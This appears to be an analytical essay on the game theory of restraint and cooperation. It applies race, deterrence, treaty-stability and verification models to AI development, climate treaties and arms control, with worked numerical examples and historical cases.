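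The interim returns matter as well. Abraham and colleagues show that if AGI is unlikely in any one round, long-term cooperation is possible as long as mutual restraint yields more per round than mutual acceleration. This condition may be hard to meet, since AI companies sell each new model as they finish it and faster work probably brings in more money. Suppose the chance of AGI is 10 per cent a round, so that the countries can expect nine rounds of interim returns, and acceleration earns just 0.1 more in each. Mutual restraint is still better for both countries, but only by 0.1 in total. Under grim trigger with prompt detection, a country can gain 0.1 by defecting, because the racing that follows is hardly a punishment.

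### When rivals can slow down together

In RAND's model, a single breakthrough ends the contest. Capabilities might instead grow continuously and become dangerous when they get ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Andrew Koh analyze this case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, finished in September 2026, the same month as several public calls to slow AI development.

Two firms choose their development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives) can be constant above the threshold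 or rise with the distance from it. *Pacing* means developing at speed g to stay exactly on the threshold.

A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. The result depends on where the hazard lies relative to two cutoffs.

- **(1 − g)(α − β)** is the extra growth in profits that each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. Below this hazard, both earn more by racing together than by pacing together.
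- **(1 − g)α** is the growth that a leading firm gives up by pacing while its rival goes on racing. Above this hazard, the leader prefers to slow down for a while even so, because for as long as it stays ahead, its own pace determines the risk.

If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table assumes a constant hazard above the threshold and a discount rate of 3, which Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples. Payoffs are per unit of initial profit, for two firms that both start at the threshold.

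| Hazard | Both pace for ever | Both race for ever | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.44 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.36 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.29 | Pacing, but not universal racing |

(If the hazard rises with distance, the cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally costly. Below the lower cutoff, racing is provably the only outcome for level firms if they also discount the future heavily. With these numbers, the discount rate and the hazard must add up to more than 5.)

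Restraint fails where the risk is low compared with the profits from going faster, but a risk that is low in this sense can still be very dangerous. A hazard of 0.4 is below the lower cutoff, yet it gives a 33 per cent chance of disaster in one unit of time, and disaster is certain eventually if two firms race at that hazard forever.

Retaliation cannot help below the lower cutoff either. The firms there are in something like the deadlock described earlier, since both prefer racing to pacing and neither has anything to threaten the other with. They count only their own lost profits, not the deaths a disaster would cause. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of the wider losses into account. Rivals can enforce on each other only what they jointly want, which seriously limits what cooperation can achieve. The failure can be described as defection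 only if the two firms together are seen as defecting against everyone else.

Between the cutoffs, both firms do better if both pace, but each has to trust the other to do so. The threat of a race is enough to sustain pacing if each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever after any departure. This grim trigger strategy doesn't require the usual minimum discount factor, because each firm sees the other's speed immediately and a defector gains no head start. But a firm that expects its rival to race should race too, even though it may lose little by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.345 by racing against a rival that always races, and 0.340 by pacing until the rival catches up.

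Restraint also has to begin in time. If both firms are already above the threshold, they must pause until safety catches up, and they lose growth and remain exposed to disaster while they wait. At a hazard of 0.75, two level firms in the example above will wait only if the pause lasts less than about 0.085 units of time; otherwise they race.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth by staying on the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. But a measure that only reduces the danger of being above the threshold can have the opposite effect, as in the model of Stafford and colleagues. With g at 0.5, reducing the hazard from 0.75 to 0.4 would make permanent pacing impossible. The kind of safety work therefore matters as well as the amount.

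Cooperation between firms is not always safe. If the hazard is between the cutoffs and the firms are very patient, they can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

### Hidden progress and mistrust

AI companies usually have more capable systems in the laboratory than on the market. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between a firm developing a capability and deploying it. In their model, only deployed systems earn profits, create risk and become visible to the rival. A firm can now race in secret for L units of time and build a lead before its rival responds.

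Below the lower cutoff, pacing remains impossible at any lag. If the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff but is high enough to make pacing worthwhile, the firms can sustain pacing only up to a maximum lag. With a constant hazard of 0.75 and the other numbers above, that maximum is about 0.27 units of time, during which the profits of two pacing firms would grow by 14 per cent. The calculation has the same form as the one for delayed detection in the prisoner's dilemma. Racing unseen for ever would be worth 0.44, compared with 0.40 for pacing and 0.36 for open racing. When the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, the firms can sustain pacing at any lag, because each would pace without any threat.

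*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which two firms each advance until they stop for good, and the more advanced firm determines the risk. A firm that has stopped cannot punish its rival by starting again, so restraint depends on the rival stopping too. This is enough if each firm sees at once when the other stops. At a certain level of technology, a firm would want to stop if its rival did. When one firm stops there, the other has no reason to go on, so neither goes past that level.

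Even a monopolist would develop the technology up to a certain point, and two competing firms never stop before that point. In several of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the upper limit for competitors is close to the monopolist's stopping point. In those cases, competition adds little danger as long as both firms are rational and each can see what the other does.

If firms are slow enough to detect that a rival has stopped, however, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. With faster detection, every equilibrium ends in stopping, but each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped.

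A firm may also suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If this suspicion is strong, the firms always race to disaster. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or race forever. With moderate suspicion, better detection can at first do harm, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof. A firm that would have stopped unconditionally now waits for the other to stop first. Immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is fast enough.

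### Sabotage as a threat

A state that responds to a rival's racing by racing too may act too late. It could instead threaten to sabotage the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose basing deterrence on this threat. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the bid. They might start by covertly degrading the training of its AI systems, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb its data centres as a last resort.

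The threat of sabotage directly lowers T, the payoff from racing alone, instead of relying on a long future of mutual defection. Suppose a state would get 5 from racing alone, but its rival has a probability q of wrecking the project, which would leave the state with 1. Racing is then worth 5 − 4q on average, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint if q is above one half. The threat can therefore deter racing even if neither side is patient and there are no later rounds. But it is credible only if the rival would do better by carrying it out than by letting the other state win. If losing the race would give the rival 0, sabotage must leave it with more than 0 after any retaliation, which might not be the case if there is a substantial risk of nuclear war.

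Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats sabotage as the problem. In his one-round model of the United States and China, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry even less stable. The result for repeated rounds contrasts with the folk theorem, in which repetition makes cooperation possible. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes existential risks that accumulate over time. A state whose data centre fails will also find it hard to tell whether its rival was enforcing restraint or trying to get ahead.

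Michael Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, that the threat isn't credible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, that there is no obvious threshold for attacking, and that a country that reached superintelligence before the strike could probably prevent it. He also thinks the analogy with nuclear deterrence is backwards, since peace held in the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM keeps both sides ready to strike first. He and colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's progress with near paranoia and may start a war by misreading it.

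Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some merit in deterrence, since it slows both sides down, but they worry that if AI projects become well protected against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile attack will remain. The guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that the scheme depends on states observing each other's progress, and that this is harder than its proponents acknowledge. A false alarm could also do much more harm here than in the games above, because a state that bombs a data centre by mistake may end up at war, whereas two states using grim trigger lose the benefits of cooperation.

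Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. States that fear domination will consider sabotage with or without a doctrine for it, so it is safer to agree on escalation steps, inspections and which activities would provoke a response. They propose that AI research that runs without human involvement should be one such activity. They think this research would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact thresholds. For example, the United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit.

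This is a good reply if governments already see a rival's lead as a threat to their survival, but Mazarr doubts that they do. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, and reads the evidence as showing that neither Washington nor Beijing sees a moment of decisive defeat approaching. If he is right, announcing a policy of sabotage could create the fear that the policy is meant to manage. But if a sudden leap is possible, governments would need sabotage most when they had the least time to detect the leap, confirm it and act.

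Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States spend heavily on making its systems and society hard to cripple. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience raises S, as a secure nuclear deterrent does for a country that signs an arms treaty. A country that could ride out a rival's temporary lead would also have less reason to strike on doubtful evidence.

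## Treaties that must enforce themselves

The threat of retaliation works best between two rivals. When dozens of states cooperate and one defects, the others may prefer to keep cooperating without it, so the defector loses little. A treaty also binds only the states that accept it, and most treaties let a member leave after giving notice.

Economists therefore ask whether a treaty would hold together if every state acted in its own interest. A group of members is a *stable coalition* if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

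### Why the fourth state stays out

Suppose each of ten states can make an effort that takes 2.5 units from it and gives every state, itself included, 1 unit. This is the public goods game again, so a state acting alone makes no effort. The members of a treaty decide together, and they make the effort only if they gain from it as a group. If *m* members make the effort, each gets *m* − 2.5 units and each outsider gets *m*.

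| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (effort would bring −0.5, so they make none) | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – |

A treaty with three members is stable. If one of them left, the other two would stop making the effort, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. A fourth state doesn't join, because the treaty survives without it. It gets 3 outside and would get only 1.5 inside. A treaty of all ten is unstable for the same reason. A state that leaves gets 9 instead of 7.5, because the other nine still get 6.5 each and so keep making the effort.

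Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, use the same ratio of cost to benefit and find that the treaty has three members whenever there are at least three states. It produces a total gain of 22.5 out of a possible 75 with ten states, and less than 2 per cent of the possible gain with 190.

The nine remaining members could threaten to stop for good if anyone left. But as with grim trigger, they would have good reason to start again, since each would lose 6.5 a year by stopping. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett therefore considers the folk theorem a poor guide to treaties. He argues that if the parties can renegotiate, a treaty among three or more states may be unable to sustain full cooperation.

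### Large treaties that achieve little

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two models, one in which states choose once and one in which they meet repeatedly and can renegotiate. In both models, self-enforcing treaties tend to be small, and they can be large only when full cooperation would benefit states little more than no cooperation.

In the example above, the stable treaty has the smallest number of members that can gain from the effort. Suppose there are 200 states and the effort costs 190.5 instead of 2.5. The stable treaty now has 191 members, but each gains only 0.5 and would gain only 9.5 if all 200 joined. At a cost of 2.5, full cooperation would bring each state 197.5, yet only three join. When cooperation is very valuable, a state can safely leave because the remaining members will still want to continue.

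States can usually choose how much to do. In a report for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), Barrett gives an example in which each further unit of effort costs more than the last. Ten states acting alone each do 40 units and get a net benefit of 3,800. If three of them form a treaty, they each do 120 units and get 4,600, while each outsider gets 6,200. A fourth state would get only 5,600 if it joined, less than the 6,200 it gets by staying out, so it doesn't join. The treaty raises the total net benefit for all ten states from 38,000 to 57,200, but they would get 200,000 if they all cooperated and did 400 units each.

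In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus calls this the "small coalition paradox". In his simple model, ten identical countries pair off into five treaties, and their average carbon price rises from a tenth of the efficient level to a fifth.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The states are identical, the members maximize their joint payoff, and the others can punish a state for leaving only by making less effort. The number of members also depends on how costs rise with effort, and some cost functions allow a stable treaty of any size. Because the states are identical and each would rather be an outsider, nothing in the model determines which three will join. As Barrett notes in the FAO report, it is easier to see how a treaty forms when some states gain more from it than others.

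Some environmental treaties include nearly every state, which seems to contradict the theory. One explanation, from Barrett's *Consensus Treaties*, is that states may do better by negotiating a treaty they will all join. They then have to keep the required effort low, so every state free-rides by promising too little.

If only three states can build a technology, a treaty among those three may be enough. But in a race, outsiders harm the members. If each outsider in the first example also reduced every member's net benefit by 0.1, a treaty of three among ten states would leave its members worse off than no treaty (0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2). They would need a fourth member before restraint left them better off, and a fifth state would still prefer to stay out.

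### Raising the cost of staying out

Negotiators can try to change these payoffs, for example with a *minimum participation* clause, under which a treaty takes effect only when enough states have joined. If the clause in the first example required all ten states, each would expect 7.5 from joining and nothing from staying out. But if one state refused, the other nine would gain 6.5 each by dropping the clause, so the clause alone does little against free-riding. It does protect the states that sign first, because they are not bound if too few others follow.

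Trade restrictions against outsiders reduce the payoff from staying out. In the same example, an outsider saves 1.5, the cost of 2.5 minus its own benefit of 1. Suppose it also loses 0.3 in trade for every member. With three members it loses 0.9 and stays out, but with six it loses 1.8 and joins. As in the stag hunt, each state now wants to join only if most others do. A minimum participation clause helps with this. If the treaty takes effect only with seven members, each of them has six partners and no reason to leave, and the remaining states have good reason to join.

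This assumes that outsiders don't retaliate with restrictions of their own. Barrett and Dannenberg show that if outsiders do retaliate, and countries are identical, a country should join only if it expects more than half of the others to join. Sometimes the trade losses are too small to make joining worthwhile at all.

They tested this with 80 groups of five students, who could choose between a plain public goods game and one that also tied trade to contributions. In half the groups, one vote was enough to impose the link. In the others, it took a majority of three or four votes, depending on how much trade was worth, and those who voted for the link had to contribute. When trade was worth a lot, 19 of the 20 groups with the single-vote rule tried the link, and 15 of those cooperated very successfully. When trade was worth less, all 20 single-vote groups tried it, but fewer than half succeeded.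 Three quarters of the majority-rule groups tried it when trade was worth less, and they succeeded.

Payments can help states that would lose from a treaty. Suppose one of the ten states values each effort at only 0.1. If all ten join, it gets 1 in benefits at a cost of 2.5, which leaves it 1.5 worse off than with no treaty. The trade restrictions would still force it to join, because they would cost it 2.7 and staying out would save it only 2.4. The other nine can easily compensate it, since its effort is worth 9 to them. Barrett considers such payments important for making sanctions fair. He argues that payments alone barely change how much cooperation states can sustain, because the rich states must then be kept from free-riding on the payments.

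Nordhaus also worries that bargaining over payments can break up a coalition. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally and a majority decides, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of those two more than 110, and the bargaining can continue indefinitely.

Shared technical standards can also make joining a treaty more attractive as more states join. The MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships set a standard for oil tankers, and coastal states had an incentive to keep tankers that didn't meet it out of their ports. As more ports turned these tankers away, the tankers became less useful to their owners. This works for equipment that has to cross borders or fit with other countries' equipment, but not for a secret laboratory, which doesn't need access to foreign ports.

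### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the standard example of a treaty that overcame free-riding. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Scientists discovered a sharp loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the treaty within two years. According to *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance of antimicrobial resistance*, the treaty threatened industries worth more than $350 billion in today's money in the United States alone.

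Only 24 countries took part in the Montreal Protocol at first, but all members of the United Nations later ratified it. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. The ozone layer is now recovering.

The treaty combined several of the devices above: a minimum number of ratifications before it took effect, a ban on trade in CFCs between members and outsiders, and payments by richer members to cover developing members' costs. Barrett thinks the trade ban was credible because members had their own reason to want it, since without it factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and kept selling to those inside. The members also threatened to ban products made with CFCs, but never had to. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a study by Wagner that found that, because of the trade restrictions,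 early ratification by some countries led others to ratify.

The rival explanation is that the problem was easy. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, which draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cites a danger that people could understand (skin cancer), scientific agreement about its cause, and reasonable substitutes for CFCs. For most countries, the benefits of acting outweighed the costs. Some influential states would have gained even by acting alone, a situation game theorists call harmony, so they hardly needed a treaty. Researchers also disagree about how much the protocol accelerated the worldwide reductions in CFCs.

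Cheap substitutes probably explain why the leading countries wanted large cuts, but they don't explain as well why everyone else joined. China and India, for example, ratified only after members had agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for developing countries. If the game had been harmony for every state, nobody could have held out for payment. The availability of substitutes also depended partly on the treaty, since a chemical company has more reason to develop a substitute if it expects governments to ban the original.

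So the protocol is good evidence that trade restrictions and payments can spread cooperation from a willing core to the rest of the world, but much weaker evidence that they could create that core. A state that gives up a decisive weapon may have no substitute for it.

### Climate clubs

Nordhaus proposed using trade in a similar way against climate change. Each member of his *climate club* would make emitters pay at least an agreed price per ton of carbon dioxide, and would put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. The tariff need not depend on the carbon emitted in making those goods, because its purpose is to get countries to join.

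He gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club of all the other high-income countries, with a carbon price of $25 a ton.

| Tariff on outsiders | US net benefit if it joins | US net benefit if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion a year | $7.0 billion a year |
| 4 per cent | $35.5 billion a year | −$8.6 billion a year |

Most of the change comes from trade. The United States would gain $36.7 billion as a member by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders, and would lose $15.6 billion as an outsider. In Nordhaus's model, countries profit from imposing a small tariff, so punishing outsiders doesn't hurt the countries that do it.

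Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. No region joined without a tariff. At $25 a ton, a tariff of 3 per cent was enough to achieve all the potential gains, and at $50 a ton, 5 per cent achieved nearly all of them. At $100 a ton, even a 10 per cent tariff didn't bring every region in, because many preferred to pay the tariff. With medium tariffs, aiming for $100 produced a lower average carbon price than aiming for $50. He estimated that a worldwide price of $50 would cut emissions by 36 per cent and a price of $100 by 72 per cent, so with 2011 technology the club works for moderate cuts but not reliably for deep ones.

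The model also assumes that nobody retaliates. Nordhaus proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation, but Barrett and Dannenberg reply that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible. Barrett had already warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. He preferred separate but linked agreements on different parts of the problem.

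The closest thing to a climate club in 2026 is the European Union's carbon border charge, which has applied since January to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must pay for the emissions from making these goods, at a price tied to the EU's carbon market, and can deduct any carbon price the producer has paid at home. The charge starts small and is due to reach its full level in 2034, as the EU withdraws free emission permits from its own producers.

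The EU charge does reward other governments for pricing carbon, since they can then collect money that would otherwise go to Europe. But there is no club to join, and the charge covers only the carbon in a few goods. Suppose a country emits 500 million tons a year, of which 5 million come from making such goods for Europe. It can avoid the charge by pricing those 5 million tons and leaving the other 99 per cent alone. Nordhaus considered duties of this kind and concluded that they do little to induce countries to participate. He gave the example of American coal power. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a duty on those exports would hardly matter. The EU charge protects European producers from competitors who pay nothing for carbon, but it gives other countries little reason to price most of their emissions.

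### When nobody knows where the danger begins

States may not need trade restrictions to enforce a treaty if they know the threshold for catastrophe. If each state's contribution decides whether the world crosses that threshold, a state that free-rides brings the catastrophe on itself, so "nature herself enforces an agreement", as Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*.

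Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Each chip contributed paid every player in the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

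Some groups faced an uncertain loss (between €10 and €20), some an uncertain threshold (between 100 and 200 chips), and some both. A spinning wheel determined the uncertain values at the end.

| What was uncertain | Average proposed target | Average contribution | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
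| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not harm cooperation. But when players were unsure of the threshold for disaster, 16 of the 20 groups contributed so little that disaster was certain. These players proposed higher targets than the others but gave about half as much. Most gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent of players who knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged.

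The payoffs explain the difference. When the threshold is known to be 150, a player who gives 15 chips spends €6. If everyone else gives 15 and he gives nothing, he saves the €6 but loses €15 because the group misses the threshold. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 including the €0.05 return that each player gets on every chip. Since the chip costs €1, a player does better by keeping it, even though giving it would be worth €2 to the whole group, and this makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

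Better science would help only if it narrowed the range a great deal. With these payoffs, a player gains from buying the last chip only if the range is no wider than about 15 chips. In a later experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that behavior changes sharply around such a dividing line. Still, an uncertain threshold is better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that groups cooperate more when they know that a threshold exists somewhere.

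This matters for dangerous technology because its thresholds are rarely known. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could pace themselves because both knew exactly where the danger began. If they had known only that it lay somewhere ahead, each might have reasoned that one more step was unlikely to cross the threshold. Ignorance and defection are also hard to separate as obstacles, because the players who defected under an uncertain threshold had the same selfish motives as those who knew the threshold and mostly cooperated.

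### Compliance and depth

States usually comply with the treaties they join. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in "On Compliance" (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995), concluded that penalties are mostly unnecessary and may do harm. In their view, states that break a treaty usually do so because its wording is unclear, because they lack the money or administrative capacity to carry it out, or because the changes it requires take time. They recommended managing these problems with reporting, technical help and persuasion, so scholars call this the managerial school.

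George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected in "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (1996) that states may comply because treaties require so little of them. They measure a treaty's *depth* by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. In the example from the FAO report, states acting alone do 40 units of effort. If a treaty required 41, a state that broke it would gain only 0.125, and nearly everyone would comply. If the treaty required the full 400, a state that went back to 40 while the others complied would gain 16,200. A good record under the first treaty is no evidence of how states would behave under the second.

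The managerial school can answer that shallow treaties sometimes become deep. The Montreal Protocol at first required members only to halve their use of the main CFCs, and they later agreed to phase them out completely. Reporting and technical help may have made that possible. Downs and his colleagues would say that the deeper version needed stronger enforcement, and the protocol did have the trade ban.

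Barrett thinks both sides overlook participation. A state that finds a treaty too demanding can withdraw legally, so a treaty must give its members a reason to stay. If it does, they will also comply, because the worst a member can credibly do is behave like an outsider, and a penalty large enough to deter states from leaving will deter that too. He criticizes the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, for bargaining over emission limits before asking what kind of agreement they could enforce.

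Barrett's example is Russia, which threatened not to comply with the Montreal Protocol in the 1990s. The other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and he reports that the trade threat worked. But donors also helped pay to close Russia's CFC factories, as the managerial school would have advised. We can't tell from this case whether the threat or the money mattered more.

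## Verification and the record of arms control

Retaliation and trade bans deter only the breaches that somebody notices. A government can hide a weapons programme more easily than a shipment of refrigerators, and the longer it can hide one, the weaker the threat of retaliation becomes. *Verification* is how the parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. They can spy on each other and take satellite photographs without permission, but they need consent to carry out inspections.

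In principle, an honest state could prove that it is honest by letting inspectors go wherever they like. States seldom do this, even though the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016 and rivals could often get the same result for less money by agreeing to arm less. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors learn too much. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also reveal how to attack it.

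### When no level of inspection works

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and the other watches it. The watching state can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own, all of which are costly. Or the two can make a deal in which the first state stays unarmed and the second makes concessions in return. The deal has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** the watching state must be likely enough to detect cheating that the other state doesn't try it.
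- **Security:** what the watching state learns must not be so useful that it would rather attack or start an arms race than keep the deal.

A simplified example shows how the two can conflict. Suppose state B gets 3 by keeping an agreement, 5 by cheating unseen and 1 if state A catches it cheating. With these payoffs, the same as in the earlier example of sabotage, B complies if the chance of detection is at least 50 per cent. A's spies and satellites alone would detect cheating only 20 per cent of the time, so inspections have to make up the difference. A also gets 3 by keeping the agreement. If A breaks it, A gets 1 plus the military value of what its inspectors have learned.

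| Value to A of what each extra 10 points of detection reveals | Least detection that deters B | Most detection B can safely allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 100% | Many agreements work |
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% | A few agreements work |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | No agreement works |

In the last row, B would cheat if the chance of detection were below 50 per cent, and A would turn on B if it were above 40 per cent. Both would be better off with an agreement, but no level of inspection makes an agreement safe. B will refuse the necessary inspections even if it has no plans to arm, so A can't tell from the refusal whether B plans to arm.

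A larger temptation makes agreement harder. If undetected cheating were worth 9 to B, detection would have to reach 75 per cent, and the agreements in the middle row would fail too. Better satellites make agreement easier. If A could detect half of all cheating from outside, the two states would need no inspectors. If inspectors learned nothing of military value, an agreement would be possible however great the temptation, because B could let A see everything. Coe and Vaynman prove this last result in their own model, and their online appendix extends the main results to two states that can both arm.

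How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the weapon. Plants that make plutonium or enriched uranium are usually large, few and slow. Turning the material into a bomb is a smaller job that a state can pass off as testing ordinary explosives, so inspectors would have to visit many military bases to rule it out. A limit of a hundred weapons is also easier to verify than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when each side has a hundred.

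### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations, including those over Iraq's weapons. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to his Special Security Office. That office was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, and that belief contributed to the invasion of 2003.

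Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count the ships and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have checked them. Britain refused inspections because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen. A British minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

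In the Cold War, the trade-off came up in almost every negotiation. President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal of 1955 would have let each superpower photograph the other from the air. As War on the Rocks points out, Soviet security then depended on hiding Soviet weakness, so the plan would have given the Americans a great deal of intelligence. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count silos from space.

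Satellites could not reliably find missiles on mobile launchers, so in the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Negotiators later settled on narrower measures, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

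These cases are good evidence that governments worry about the trade-off, but weaker evidence that it decided the outcome. The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that money safer inspections would have saved. The INF Treaty also came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in the Soviet Union, and he may have judged inspections harmless because he wanted a treaty. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that domestic political change can open the way to arms control, according to New Books Network's summary (2026).

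The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubts that verification is the real obstacle. It argues that hostile states won't limit the weapons their plans depend on, and that Washington is usually reluctant to act on the violations it finds. If a state refuses such limits, the game is deadlock and there would be no agreement to inspect. If A doesn't act on violations, B would get 5 in the example above even if A caught it cheating.

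### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then greatly expanded its germ weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Many of them worked for Biopreparat, an organization that officially made vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat for the deaths.

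Western governments suspected a breach, but they got a detailed inside account only in 1989, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected. That was 14 years after the convention took effect. The delay was slightly longer than the maximum at which the threat of retaliation could still deter cheating in the earlier calculation, which used a discount factor of 0.95 a year. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

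The Biological Weapons Convention mostly formalised existing American restraint, since President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. It did not restrain the Soviet Union. It may have discouraged other states by making germ weapons disreputable, but outside observers cannot distinguish a state that held back for this reason from one that never wanted the weapons.

Inspectors might not have solved the problem. A germ weapons plant can be small and can resemble a vaccine factory, so inspectors would have needed access to many laboratories. Negotiators began work on an inspection system in 1995, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials said it would expose defence research and trade secrets without catching cheats. If they were right, the draft failed both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements.

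### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without the bomb promised not to acquire it and to accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament.

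India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, cheated and announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa secretly built six bombs and dismantled them before joining in 1991.

Nuclear inspections are easier to accept than biological ones because they focus on nuclear material, which comes from a few large plants that are often civilian. Coe and Vaynman use the same point to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to those bases could have helped the United States choose targets for an attack.

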